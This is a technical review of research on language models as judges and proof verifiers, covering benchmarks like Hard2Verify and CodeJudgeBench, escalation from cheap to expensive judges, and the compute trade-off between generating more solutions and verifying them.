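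Models were about as likely to accept an answer when judging it as its author as when acting as a separate judge. Qwen3-8B accepted 61.4% of its answers when it judged them immediately after giving them, and 61.7% when it was a separate judge that could see the reasoning. The risk in having a model judge its own answers therefore probably comes from the judge having the same gaps in knowledge, rather than from it recognizing its own work.

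### Code written by reasoning models

*CodeJudgeBench* tests judges on pairs of two answers, both by strong generators. Its problems are 1,055 programming-contest tasks published between May 2023 and April 2025. The generators include Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Sonnet and Opus, and Gemini 2.5 Pro and Flash, most of which also appear among the judges. Its 5,352 pairs cover three tasks:

- In 2,103 pairs, the judge picks the program that solves the problem.
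- In 2,409 pairs, it sees a faulty program with its error message and picks the repair that works.
- In 840 pairs, it picks the test case with the correct output. The two test cases have different inputs, so the judge can't simply compare their outputs.

Problem selection follows JudgeBench. The judges can't run code. Each judge sees every pair in both orders, and its score is the average of the two. Every judge did clearly worse on the program-writing pairs than on the coding pairs in earlier sets, whose answers mostly come from weaker models such as GPT-4o. Gemini 2.5 Pro, for example, was almost perfect on JudgeBench's coding pairs.

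The benchmark's researchers also rated each pair as easy, medium or hard, depending on how many of the best judges got it right. Their counts show how much the generator matters. These are the shares of hard pairs among the program-writing pairs:

| Generator | Pairs | Rated hard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 325 | 22% |
| Claude 4 Opus | 200 | 33% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 285 | 34% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 389 | 40% |
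| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 430 | 45% |
| Qwen3-235B | 218 | 52% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 256 | 53% |

Within each company's range, the stronger or newer models tend to produce more hard pairs, which fits the results of Zhou and colleagues. But strength can't be the whole explanation, because Claude 4 Opus produced fewer hard pairs than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, a small and cheap model. Selection also contributes, since a stronger generator solves the easy problems every time and its pairs come from the harder ones. The counts don't separate this effect from the possibility that a stronger generator's bugs are harder to see.

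Reasoning judges did best on these pairs. Qwen3-8B with thinking on beat judges with up to 70 billion parameters that were trained specifically for judging but don't reason at length. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning, because the 70-billion-parameter judges are fine-tuned versions of Llama 3.1, a 2024 model, and Qwen3 is a year newer. But it does show that a small judge can beat a much larger one on answers from generators stronger than either. Similarly, J4R's 7-billion-parameter judge matched GPT-4o's two-order score on ReasoningJudgeBench. Even with reasoning, the order of the answers could still change a judge's accuracy substantially.

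The judges also did better when they saw the generator's full response, including its comments and explanations, than when they saw only the code. Tu and colleagues found the opposite with DeepSeek's reasoning. One likely reason is that these judges compare two answers. Both answers come with a persuasive explanation, so persuasiveness doesn't favor either one, and the explanations may help the judge find where the programs diverge. These judges also write their own analysis before the verdict, which Tu and colleagues' judges couldn't do. None of these studies tested the two differences separately.

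CodeJudgeBench comes closest to testing judges on answers from equally strong models, but its models date from 2025. *JEV-as-a-Judge* and *To Jev or Not to Jev* test judges from late 2026, but take their hard pairs from sets published in 2024 and 2025. Neither measures how well GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5.5 would judge hard pairs written by an equally recent model. For mathematics, *Hard2Verify* (2025) compares results across generators on open-ended problems, where a verifier has to check every step.

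## Checking proofs written by frontier models

A judge checking a proof lacks most of what helps it with a hard pair. With only one solution to read, it can't look for the step where two solutions diverge or assume that a correct one is present. It usually can't compare a final answer with its own either, because the problem already states what has to be proved. A reference proof is less useful than a reference answer, since a correct proof may use a completely different approach. A single unsupported step also makes the proof invalid, even if the conclusion is true.

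*Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tests verifiers under these conditions. Its 80 problems, all published since 2024, come from ten olympiad-level competitions, and nearly half are from the shortlists of the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO). GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote solutions in separate steps, with reasoning on and without tools. After the researchers discarded badly formed responses, 200 solutions remained, 78.5% of which answer open-ended questions. Fifty-two annotators, most with graduate degrees in mathematics or a related field, spent over 500 hours labelling the 1,860 steps.

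A step is labelled correct only if it follows from the earlier steps and every theorem it cites applies. A step that depends on an earlier mistake counts as wrong, even if its own logic is fine. By this standard, 780 steps are wrong, and the published percentages imply that only 42 of the 200 solutions have no wrong step. Only 4 of Claude Sonnet 4's 72 solutions are flawless.

The 158 flawed solutions average nearly five wrong steps each, and many of these steps presumably inherit an earlier mistake. A verifier that spots the original mistake can mark those later steps wrong without finding another one. Pandit and colleagues therefore set three tasks: label every step, decide whether the whole solution is correct, and name the first wrong step.

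### Balanced F1

Since 58% of the steps are correct, a verifier that approves everything is right 58% of the time. To stop this from looking like an achievement, Pandit and colleagues report balanced F1, the harmonic mean of a, the share of correct steps that the verifier accepts, and r, the share of incorrect steps that it rejects:

$$\text{balanced F1} = \frac{2\,a\,r}{a + r}$$

A verifier that approves everything has a = 100% and r = 0%, so its balanced F1 is 0%, but its balanced accuracy, the ordinary average of a and r, is 50%. Llama-3.3-70B comes close to this when asked to find the first error. It accepted 41 of the 42 flawless solutions (a = 97.6%) but found the first error in only 2 of the 158 flawed ones (r = 1.3%), so its balanced accuracy is 49.4% and its balanced F1 is 2.5%.

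A verifier that labels each step by coin flip scores 50. Pandit and colleagues also use 50 as the guessing level for finding the first error, which is too high because a guess must identify the right step. The solutions have about nine steps each, so a verifier that reports no error half the time and otherwise names a random step would score about 10.

### What the verifiers missed

The researchers tested 29 verifiers. Here are eight of them:

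| Verifier | Correct steps accepted | Incorrect steps rejected | Balanced F1: steps | Balanced F1: whole solution | Balanced F1: first error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 94.5 | 61.7 | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 90.3 | 47.6 | 62.3 | 72.8 | 45.4 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 60.4 | 73.4 | 39.3 |
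| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 35.5 | 64.9 | 37.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 98.2 | 14.1 | 24.7 | 33.6 | 21.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

The verifiers differ almost entirely in how they judge incorrect steps. Every verifier in the table accepts at least 88% of the correct steps, and the weak ones also accept almost all the incorrect ones.

Even GPT-5 often rejects a flawed solution without finding where it first goes wrong. Its step labels led it to reject 148 of the 158 flawed solutions, but the first step it marked was the true first error in only 107 of them. (This is a little better than its result when asked directly for the first error. Judging every step in turn also helped Gemini 2.5 Pro, by 10 points, but it hurt several weaker models.)

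Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B is a process reward model, a model trained to score each step of a solution. It scored 37.3 here, compared with 78.3 on ProcessBench, an earlier test of finding the first error. Only about a tenth of ProcessBench's questions are open-ended, and weaker models wrote its solutions. Process reward models typically learn to estimate whether a step can still lead to the correct final answer, rather than whether the step is justified. The 37.3 is less precise than the other models' scores because the published percentages for this model are consistent with a sample of only 100 solutions.

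One of the missed errors is in Gemini 2.5 Pro's solution to problem A6 on the 2023 IMO shortlist. Gemini showed that an equation holds for one input, then treated it as an identity between polynomials and matched their coefficients. That doesn't follow. For example, x² and 2x − 1 are equal at x = 1 but have different coefficients. Seed-OSS-36B, a fairly strong open verifier from ByteDance, approved the step without mentioning the error. The calculation at the single point may well have been correct, which would make the error easy to miss.

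All three generators also served as verifiers, and all three caught Claude Sonnet 4's errors most easily. This fits the general tendency for stronger generators to make less visible mistakes, but strength doesn't fully explain the ranking. GPT-5 wrote more flawless solutions than Gemini 2.5 Pro, yet both models had the most trouble catching Gemini's errors.

Pandit and colleagues also compared how often each model wrote correct steps with how often it labelled its own steps correctly. The second figure was nearly always higher, which they take as a hopeful sign that checking is easier than solving. This is weak evidence, because a model that approved all its own steps would score the same on both measures. A higher second figure shows only that the model rejected more wrong steps than right ones.

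### Longer reasoning and voting

Qwen3-8B with thinking on scored 53.5 on steps, higher than all six general models in the test that don't reason at length, including GPT-4.1 and the much larger Kimi K2. Holding the model fixed gives a cleaner comparison. Going from low to high reasoning effort raised gpt-oss-120B's score from 61.5 to 74.6, gpt-oss-20B's from 59.7 to 70.9, and GPT-5's by about 9 points.

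Pandit and colleagues then tested whether many short judgments could replace a long one. They sampled 32 low-effort judgments of each solution from gpt-oss-20B and took majority votes over 4 to 16 of them. The votes scored hardly better than a single short judgment and far below a single long one. Their explanation is that the steps of a proof depend on each other, so a verifier gains more from reasoning longer about each step than from repeated short readings.

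Another possible explanation is the arithmetic of majority voting. Suppose a short judgment has a 70% chance of catching each error in one half of the errors and a 30% chance for each error in the other half. A majority of 15 judgments will catch the first kind 95% of the time and the second kind only 5% of the time. The overall detection rate is 50% with or without voting. Voting makes the verifier more predictable, but it can't catch an error that most of the judgments miss.

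The opposite rule, which rejects a step if any judgment flags it, would catch over 99% of the second kind. It would also reject many correct steps. If each judgment wrongly flags a correct step 5% of the time, at least one of 15 independent judgments will flag it 54% of the time. Several methods from 2026 try to keep the rare valid flags without keeping all the false ones.

In *Reasoning Jury* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2026), several models list the defects they find in a proof, then debate them under a moderator, another model that never sees the proof. Three copies of gpt-oss-120B scored 82.3 on Hard2Verify's steps, 13 points above the best copy alone. Majority voting scored 9 to 26 points lower than debate across the juries tested, because jurors often named different steps. Keeping every objection without debate did nearly as well as debate, and better for two of the six juries, so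 most of the gain appears to come from pooling the objections.

The same study reports newer scores for single models: 83.9 for GPT-5.4, 73.7 for Claude Opus 4.6 and 69.5 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The Gemini score doesn't show that the model got worse after version 2.5, because Wang and colleagues used their own prompt. The verifier is told to find specific defects, so it may leave out later steps that are wrong only because they rely on an earlier mistake, and those steps are also labelled wrong in Hard2Verify. The prompt also seems to have lowered gpt-oss-120B's score by about 5 points, so the jury's advantage over a well-prompted single copy is closer to 8 points than 13.

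GPT-5.4 scored 85.3 with the original prompt, about the same as GPT-5 a year earlier. One possible reason is that some of the remaining disagreements are about how much justification a step needs, which experts can also disagree about.

### Do small models suffice?

In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models, two from the gpt-oss family and two from Qwen3.5. The models judged whole proofs of olympiad problems that human experts had graded from 0 to 7 or marked as right or wrong. On the graded sets, only a 7 counted as correct.

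The smaller models did surprisingly well. Averaged over all tests and prompts, balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Hard2Verify shows a similar gap for whole solutions, where gpt-oss-120B trails GPT-5 by 6 points in balanced accuracy. But the smaller models were less reliable. Naik and colleagues ran each verifier three times per proof and counted how often all three verdicts agreed. The smaller models scored up to 25 points lower on this measure.

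The prompt mattered more than model size. A strict prompt that demanded step-by-step grading lowered GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by 27 points because it made the model reject correct proofs. The researchers suspect that a verifier following this prompt misses how a later part of a proof resolves an apparent problem.

The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. Naik and colleagues describe two ways this happens. The verifier may repeat the flawed reasoning and accept it, or it may fill a gap with its own argument and then credit the proof with that argument. One of their prompts uses this gap-filling to detect flaws by having the verifier repair the proof and reject it if the repair was more than trivial.

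To see how many errors the small models could find, the researchers had a coding agent, Claude Code, search for prompts that would expose them in 140 flawed proofs. gpt-oss-120B found 137 of the errors using 12 prompts, and 108 using the best single prompt. This result is weaker evidence of ability than it seems, because the agent kept revising the prompts on these same proofs, and some prompts led the model to reject over a third of correct proofs. If each of 12 prompts independently led it to reject only 10% of correct proofs, 72% of correct proofs would be rejected at least once.

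The final version of the verifier makes 12 calls, five with a general prompt and seven with specialised ones, and accepts a proof if at least eight calls approve it, so five objections are enough to reject it. On one test, this raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2% and its consistency from 76.8% to 92.0%, about level with the frontier models. The paper elsewhere gives the largest accuracy gain as 9.1 points, but these figures show a gain of 9.7. The gains carried over to models the agent hadn't tuned the prompts for. Some of the extra consistency comes simply from using more calls, since a verdict based on 12 calls varies less than one based on a single call.

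These results concern competition problems and measure only whether the verdict was correct. *AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested verifiers on 888 proofs of university-level statements and also checked the verifiers' reasons against expert annotations. To make the sample hard, it kept mainly proofs on which a 35-billion-parameter verifier had been inconsistent.

| Verifier | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Balanced F1: verdict | Balanced F1: verdict and reasons |
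|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, highest effort | 78.9 | 73.3 | 76.0 | 64.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1 | 70.6 | 74.1 | 65.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0 | 49.0 | 64.4 | 55.2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 95.2 | 38.7 | 55.0 | 47.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4 | 37.9 | 54.4 | 51.0 |

GPT-5.5 rejected 73.3% of invalid proofs, but only 55.1% for the right reasons. Its diagnosis was therefore wrong or incomplete in about a quarter of its correct rejections.

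Claude Opus 4.8 accepted flawed proofs about as readily as gpt-oss-120B did, although it scored much higher at writing proofs for the benchmark's undergraduate problems (59.0 versus 20.5).

### Checking a proof in parts

In a long proof, a verifier must keep track of exactly what each earlier result established. In *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification*, Barkallah, Bailey and colleagues (2026) try to make this easier by rewriting the proof before checking it. A model breaks the proof into modules, each with its premises, its conclusion and an argument in ordinary language. The same model then checks each module separately, assuming that the results cited in it have been proved. A final model call reviews all the reported errors and determines which ones matter. The procedure runs several times, and a proof passes only if every run accepts it.

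The layout resembles that of a formal proof, which a computer can check, but it doesn't require translating advanced mathematics into a formal language. Because a language model still does the checking, correctness isn't guaranteed.

A solution to problem 6 of the 2024 IMO shows how the method can help. An early result is that a set S can't contain both d and −d. A later lemma uses this result as if it meant that all nonzero members of S have the same sign. The set {1, −2} satisfies the first condition but violates the second. In the rewritten proof, the earlier result is right next to the argument that misuses it, and the verifier caught the mismatch.

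On Hard2Verify, GPT-5.4 mini found about 90% of the wrong steps over eight runs, whether it read the original proofs or the rewritten ones. With the rewritten proofs, it raised 28% fewer false objections per solution. Even rewriting and grading the proof in a single call beat the ordinary method. However, the rewrite may silently repair a gap, as some verifiers do, and so hide the error. Barkallah and colleagues address this with an optional step that compares the rewritten proof with the original.

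Research papers are much harder. The same researchers collected 100 papers whose authors had later corrected an error. After eight runs, each method still missed roughly 40% of these errors. In a separate set of 16 research-level proofs by AI systems, referees had found 24 errors. GPT-5.5 found 66% of them in a single run with the new method and 54% without it. The difference is about three errors, which is too small to settle which method is better.

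*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) separates finding errors from confirming them. Its system, OSVerify, searches the whole proof and progressively smaller parts of it for possible errors. A separate call, repeated 16 times, then checks whether each proposed error is real and serious enough to invalidate the proof. Confirming a specific error should be easier than finding one, and this design keeps a valid objection from being outvoted by judgments that missed the problem.

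The goal is to reject as many flawed proofs as possible while losing few good ones. With at most 5% of valid proofs rejected, these are the shares of invalid proofs that each method rejected:

| Model and method | Hard2Verify | Research-level proofs |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, 16 votes | 69.2 | 35.9 |
| gpt-oss-120B, OSVerify | 84.7 | 58.0 |
| GPT-5 mini, 16 votes | 82.9 | 42.6 |
| GPT-5 mini, OSVerify | 85.7 | 60.0 |

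On Hard2Verify, the weaker verifier gains 15.5 points and the stronger one only 2.8. Both gain much more on the research-level proofs, which are longer, so dividing the search helps more. All these figures are somewhat optimistic, because Nie and colleagues chose each rejection threshold on the same proofs they tested on. If they used all 42 flawless solutions in Hard2Verify, the 5% limit on wrongful rejections allows only two.

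Frontier models can miss errors in research proofs even when they check repeatedly. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes an AI-assisted proof of the Manin constant conjecture, a problem in number theory that had been open for over 55 years. Twelve rounds of checks by Claude Opus 5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra found no error in an early draft, but OSVerify, also running on frontier models, found one. OSVerify also found mistakes in all 11 OpenAI preprints that Nie and colleagues gave it. Experts confirmed the mistakes, though the main results still held after revision. These cases suggest that how a verifier organises its search still matters, even with the strongest models, but they don't show how many false objections the experts had to read.

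### Solutions written by students

Nearly all the proofs in these tests come from language models. In *RealMath-Eval*, Mao, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges do as well on human work. They collected 224 student answers to 14 high-school exam problems and had language models write another 224 in the style of students. Human experts graded both sets. The judges reasoned before scoring and had a reference solution with a marking scheme. The table shows how often the judges' grades differed from the experts' by two points or more.

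| Judge | Students' answers | Models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 Plus | 26.3% | 17.4% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 28.7% | 12.8% |
| GPT-5.2 | 41.1% | 26.9% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 48.7% | 43.4% |

When a second person regraded 50 of the students' answers, the two grades matched 82% of the time and never differed by two points, so ambiguous marking rules can't explain much of the judges' error. Human graders agree less often on olympiad proofs. *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (Ospanov, Feng et al., 2026) reports that two experts gave the same grade to only 58% of 48 solutions, most of which had planted errors. The experts still agreed with each other more closely than any of the 20 models tested agreed with the expert grades.

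Mao and colleagues attribute the gap between the two sets to the variety of human mistakes. Students' errors are more scattered than models' errors, which fall into a few recognisable patterns, and students' next steps were harder for a small language model to predict. This explanation is plausible, but the mix of grades could also matter, since a perfect answer is easier to score than one that deserves partial credit. The size of the gap is also uncertain because there are only 14 problems.

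The reviewers also examined the 64 student answers on which Gemini 3 Pro was off by at least two points. In 26 cases it misjudged how serious an error was, often by giving credit for work that followed from a wrong calculation. In 20 it was too lenient about missing logic, and in the other 18 it was misled by skipped steps or unusual presentation. Current models can solve high-school problems almost perfectly, and these judges were also given the solution. A reference answer removes most of the difficulty of judging a hard pair, but here the judge still had to follow someone else's argument and decide what it had established.

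## What a reasoning judge costs, and when the compute is better spent elsewhere

The proof checkers that miss the fewest errors call a strong model a dozen times or more for each proof, and even a single verdict takes far more compute with reasoning than without. When there are thousands of answers to judge, using reasoning only for the comparisons that need it can save money. When the goal is to find a right answer, generating more answers may also be a better use of compute than checking a few of them.

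### Accuracy and fees

In *JEV-as-a-Judge*, Yubo Li and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University compared the accuracy and fees of 17 judges: the decision model JEV, 14 other language models and two reward models. The language models had to return a verdict and its probabilities without an explanation, though the reasoning models among them could think first, mostly at low effort. The accuracy figures are single-order.

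| Judge | RewardBench | JudgeBench | Fee per 1,000 judgments | Median seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JEV | 92.5 | 78.6 | $0.044 | 0.15 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 89.1 | 64.0 | $0.39 | 0.55 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.1 | 76.0 | $0.51 | 0.87 |
| GPT-4.1 | 90.9 | 71.7 | $1.95 | 0.58 |
| GPT-5.4 | 92.5 | 90.9 | $4.81 | 1.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.3 | 87.4 | $5.04 | 3.14 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 91.1 | 88.9 | $5.89 | 2.28 |
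| GPT-5.6 Sol | 92.9 | 93.1 | $6.09 | 1.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.5 | 93.1 | $12.18 | 1.89 |

On RewardBench, which consists mostly of ordinary preference pairs, JEV ties with GPT-6 Astra at less than 1/270 of the cost. On JudgeBench, JEV trails it by 14.6 points, but GPT-5.6 Sol does as well as GPT-6 at half the price.

The fees come from a panel of 120 judgments, only a third of them from JudgeBench, so they understate the cost of judging hard pairs. On the full sets, GPT-6 costs about $5 per 1,000 answers on HaluEval (short answers that the judge checks against supplied evidence), $9 per 1,000 pairs on RewardBench and, by subtraction, about $24 per 1,000 pairs on JudgeBench. For that $24, GPT-6 gets about 146 more pairs right than JEV, at a cost of about 16 cents per additional correct pair. This is expensive compared with JEV but very cheap compared with an hour of an expert's time.

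### Where reasoning earns its fee

Li and colleagues also sorted the items by skill, pooling RewardBench, JudgeBench, HaluEval and a sample of RM-Bench:

| Skill | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chat quality | 86.1 | 83.9 |
| Refusing harmful requests | 96.5 | 94.5 |
| Checking an answer against evidence | 87.3 | 88.4 |
| Expert knowledge | 83.9 | 90.9 |
| Instruction following | 82.3 | 89.9 |
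| Code | 78.8 | 91.7 |
| Mathematics | 81.8 | 96.2 |
| Logic puzzles | 68.4 | 95.9 |

JEV and GPT-6 score about the same when the judge can tell which answer is better by reading the text, but their scores differ widely when it has to work something out. This holds even within one subject, code. On RewardBench's code-repair pairs, where the bug is visible, JEV scores 100% and GPT-6 scores 99.3%. On JudgeBench's contest problems, where the judge has to trace what the program does, JEV scores 76.2% and GPT-6 scores 97.6%.

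A second analysis measures an item's difficulty by how many of the other 13 language models got it wrong. It leaves out RM-Bench.

| Other judges that were wrong | Items | JEV | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3,286 | 99.8 | 99.7 |
| 1–2 | 639 | 95.5 | 95.8 |
| 3–5 | 359 | 71.9 | 85.0 |
| 6–9 | 255 | 40.8 | 56.1 |
| 10–13 | 311 | 9.6 | 9.6 |

Every other judge got two thirds of the items right, and on those GPT-6 costs more without being more accurate. Many of the labels are questionable on the items that all or nearly all the other judges got wrong. GPT-6's advantage is on the items in between. On JudgeBench alone, it is 29 points where three to five judges were wrong and 42 points where six to nine were. Part of this pattern is built into the measure, because two more judges can hardly disagree on an item that 13 others found easy. Still, the table shows that the choice of judge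 matters for only a small share of comparisons.

The gap on hard pairs held up in a blinded human review of the 69 JudgeBench pairs on which GPT-6 and JEV disagreed. GPT-6 won 57, JEV won 1, and 11 were undecided. GPT-6 won all 43 decided pairs in reasoning, coding and mathematics, and 14 of 15 in knowledge. The tie on RewardBench held up less well. The review covered 400 RewardBench pairs, and the judges disagreed on 29 of them. GPT-6 won 17 of those and JEV won 5, which puts GPT-6 ahead by 3 percentage points across the 400 pairs.

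I would trust the RewardBench result less, though.

The reviewer was on the research team. Claude Fable 5.1 made a second pass and agreed with the reviewer on 84% of the JudgeBench pairs but only 58% of the RewardBench pairs. An author settled the differences. Many of the RewardBench disputes are probably matters of taste.

### Escalating the doubtful pairs

If most comparisons don't need reasoning, a cheap judge can handle them, provided it can tell which ones they are. In Li and colleagues' version of escalation, JEV sees each pair in both orders, and the rule averages the two probabilities that answer A is better:

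$$\bar p(A) = \tfrac12\big[\,p_1(A,B) + 1 - p_1(B,A)\,\big]$$

Here p₁ is the probability JEV gives to whichever answer comes first. If JEV gives A 96% when A is first, and gives B 20% when B is first, the average for A is p̄(A) = (0.96 + 0.80)/2 = 0.88. The confidence is the larger of p̄(A) and 1 − p̄(A), which is 0.88 for this pair. With a threshold of 0.9, the pair goes to GPT-6, which judges it without seeing JEV's verdict.

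On JudgeBench, JEV reaches that threshold on only 123 of the 350 pairs. It is right on 116 of them, and GPT-6 would have been right on 119. On the other 227, JEV is right about 74% of the time and GPT-6 91%. Using JEV for the 123 pairs and GPT-6 for the rest scores 92.3%, compared with 93.1% for GPT-6 alone. Spending the same money on GPT-6 for randomly chosen pairs would give 89.0%, so JEV's confidence helps locate its errors.

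The saving is modest because about 65% of the pairs go to GPT-6. At the panel's prices, 1,000 pairs cost

$$2 \times \$0.044 + 0.65 \times \$12.18 \approx \$8.01$$

instead of $12.18, a saving of about a third. GPT-5.6 Sol would judge all 1,000 pairs for $6.09 and be slightly more accurate. On hard pairs, then, choosing a cheaper reasoning model saves more than putting a decision model in front of an expensive one. Escalation pays better on ordinary pairs. On RewardBench only a quarter go to GPT-6, and the combination beats GPT-6 by 1.3 points at about a quarter of its fee, because the two judges make different mistakes.

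The threshold has to suit the pairs being judged. In one version, the researchers used GPT-5.6 as the second judge and chose a threshold of 0.7 based on 96 pairs, only 32 of them from JudgeBench. That threshold worked on RewardBench but lost 4.8 points on new JudgeBench pairs. The choice of first judge also matters, mainly because it affects how many verdicts can safely be kept. Only 8% of GPT-4.1 mini's verdicts on JudgeBench pairs could be kept, which saved less than 2% of the fee. Keeping 63% of GPT-OSS 120B's verdicts lost 7.4 points.

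Escalation also can't catch mistakes that JEV makes confidently. On RM-Bench, 1.5% of JEV's confident verdicts are wrong when the right answer has the more elaborate style, and 7.9% are wrong when the wrong answer does. Escalation can't fix errors that both judges make either, which limits any combination of JEV and GPT-6 to 95.7% on JudgeBench.

### A test on new pairs

Li and colleagues then fixed the whole procedure in advance and ran it live on two sets on which JEV is weak. They used 100 labeled pairs from each set to choose the threshold, with a deliberately cautious rule. For each labeled pair, let d be −1 if escalation loses a verdict that GPT-6 alone gets right, +1 if it gains one, and 0 otherwise. A threshold is acceptable only if

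$$\bar d - 1.645\,\frac{s_d}{\sqrt n} \ge -0.02$$

where d̄ is the mean of d, s its standard deviation and n the number of labeled pairs. The left side is a pessimistic estimate of the change in accuracy. If escalation loses 2 pairs out of 100 and gains none, d̄ is −0.02 and s is 0.14, so the estimate is −4.3 points and the threshold fails. Even one lost pair gives −2.6 points and fails. With 100 labels, the rule therefore accepts little short of perfect agreement with GPT-6.

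| New pairs | Threshold | JEV alone | With escalation | GPT-6 alone | Pairs escalated | Fee compared with GPT-6 alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPE Correctness (400) | 0.95 | 78.2 | 88.2 | 88.2 | 68% | 69% |
| JudgeBench, Claude's answers (170) | 0.99 | 70.9 | 94.7 | 94.7 | 89% | 91% |

The procedure matched GPT-6's accuracy on both sets, but it cut the overall fee by only a quarter, from $16.6 to $12.5 per 1,000 pairs, and saved almost no time. On Claude's answers, it sent almost everything to GPT-6.

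Where no answer key exists, people have to label the pairs, which also costs money. If an expert charged $5 per pair (an invented price), 100 labels would cost $500, and a saving of $4.10 per 1,000 pairs would recover that after about 120,000 pairs. For hard pairs, it looks more economical to have a strong model write a reference answer once and a cheap judge check many candidates against it.

### More solutions or more checking

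Instead of using a judge that needs less compute, one can do less judging. When a model attempts a problem many times, one way to choose a final answer is to take the most common one, which is a majority vote among solutions rather than among a judge's verdicts. Another is to have a verifier check each solution and pick the one it rates highest. With the same number of solutions, using a verifier usually works better. *When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) pointed out that this comparison leaves out the compute used for checking.

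Their cost formula assumes that one model does both jobs. A model with P parameters needs about 2P arithmetic operations for each token it writes. If a solution has T tokens, a check has λT tokens, and the model checks each of S solutions V times, the total is 2PT × S(1 + λV). In units of one solution, that is

$$C(S,V) = S(1 + \lambda V)$$

The compute for majority voting is S because V = 0. Singhi and colleagues used λ = 2 for a verifier fine-tuned to write detailed checks, and λ = 1 for a model they only prompted to check.

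With a budget of 64 units and λ = 2, a majority vote can use 64 solutions. With four checks per solution, each checked solution takes 1 + 2 × 4 = 9 units, so the budget covers seven. With 32 checks, each takes 65 units, so the budget doesn't cover one. Verification with 32 checks had looked four times as efficient as voting when only the number of solutions was counted.

The results at equal compute look quite different:

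| Model and test | Compute to match voting | Compute for the reported gain | Gain over voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH | 8× | 128× | 3.8% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B, MATH | 64× | 512× | 5.4% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, MATH | 4× | 64× | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B, GPQA (science) | – | 256× | 2.5% |
| QwQ-32B, AIME 2025 | 4× | 16× | 2.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AIME 2024 | 16× | 256× | Almost double |

Voting works better than verification when compute is limited. For Llama-3.1-8B, voting stops improving at around 128 solutions, and verification overtakes it only after that. Verification's gains are also uncertain because the tests were small. The MATH tests used 128 problems and the GPQA test used 64, and a 1.7% gain on 128 problems is only about two problems.

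Verification does better than voting when the problems are hard for the model. On the hardest MATH problems, it improved on voting by up to 30% (relative), and on AIME 2024 it nearly doubled the small Llama's score. If a model usually gets a problem wrong, its most common answer is likely to be wrong, and only a verifier can pick out the rare correct one.

Even with verification, the best number of solutions grows faster with compute than the best number of checks per solution. In the experiments with Llama-3.1-8B, the first grew as C^0.57 and the second as C^0.39, where C is compute. With ten times the compute, it is therefore best to generate about 3.7 times as many solutions and check each one about 2.5 times as often.

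### Why a majority vote is hard to beat

A verifier has to agree with the majority when the majority is right and overrule it when it is wrong, as Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, explain. Suppose the majority is right on a share m of the problems, and on a further share k the correct answer is present but in the minority. If the verifier keeps a right majority with probability a and rescues a correct minority with probability b, it beats the vote only if

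$$k\,b > m\,(1-a)$$

With m = 70%, k = 15% and a = 95%, the verifier loses 3.5 points by rejecting correct majority answers, so to match voting it has to pick the right answer in more than 23% of the cases where only a minority has it. *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data* (2026) reports such losses. On school arithmetic problems where the majority was right, voting chose correctly 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%.

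One remedy is to let the verifier adjust the vote instead of replacing it. Montgomery and colleagues trained a small scalar model, with 1.5 billion parameters, to score solutions. They then tried two ways of combining its scores with the vote. The simpler one adds up the scores of all the solutions that share an answer. The other, pessimistic verification, averages them and subtracts a penalty for rare answers:

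$$\bar r_a - \alpha\,\frac{\ln N}{n_a + 1}$$

Here r̄ₐ is the average score of the solutions with answer a, nₐ is their number, N is the total number of solutions, and α is 0.5. Suppose six of ten solutions answer 42, with an average score of 0.6, and one answers 17, with a score of 0.95. Choosing the highest-scoring solution gives 17. Adding up the scores for each answer gives 3.6 for 42 and 0.95 for 17, so this method selects 42. The pessimistic scores are 0.44 for 42 and 0.37 for 17, which also selects 42.

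These are the results with 32 solutions per problem, all by an R1-distilled Qwen-32B:

| Method | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveBench mathematics | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One solution | 67.0 | 51.9 | 62.1 | 56.9 |
| Majority vote | 83.4 | 66.6 | 67.0 | 63.5 |
| Highest score | 79.1 | 60.8 | 64.1 | 63.9 |
| Summed scores | 85.6 | 68.8 | 67.5 | 65.0 |
| Pessimistic verification | 85.5 | 69.1 | 67.8 | 65.6 |

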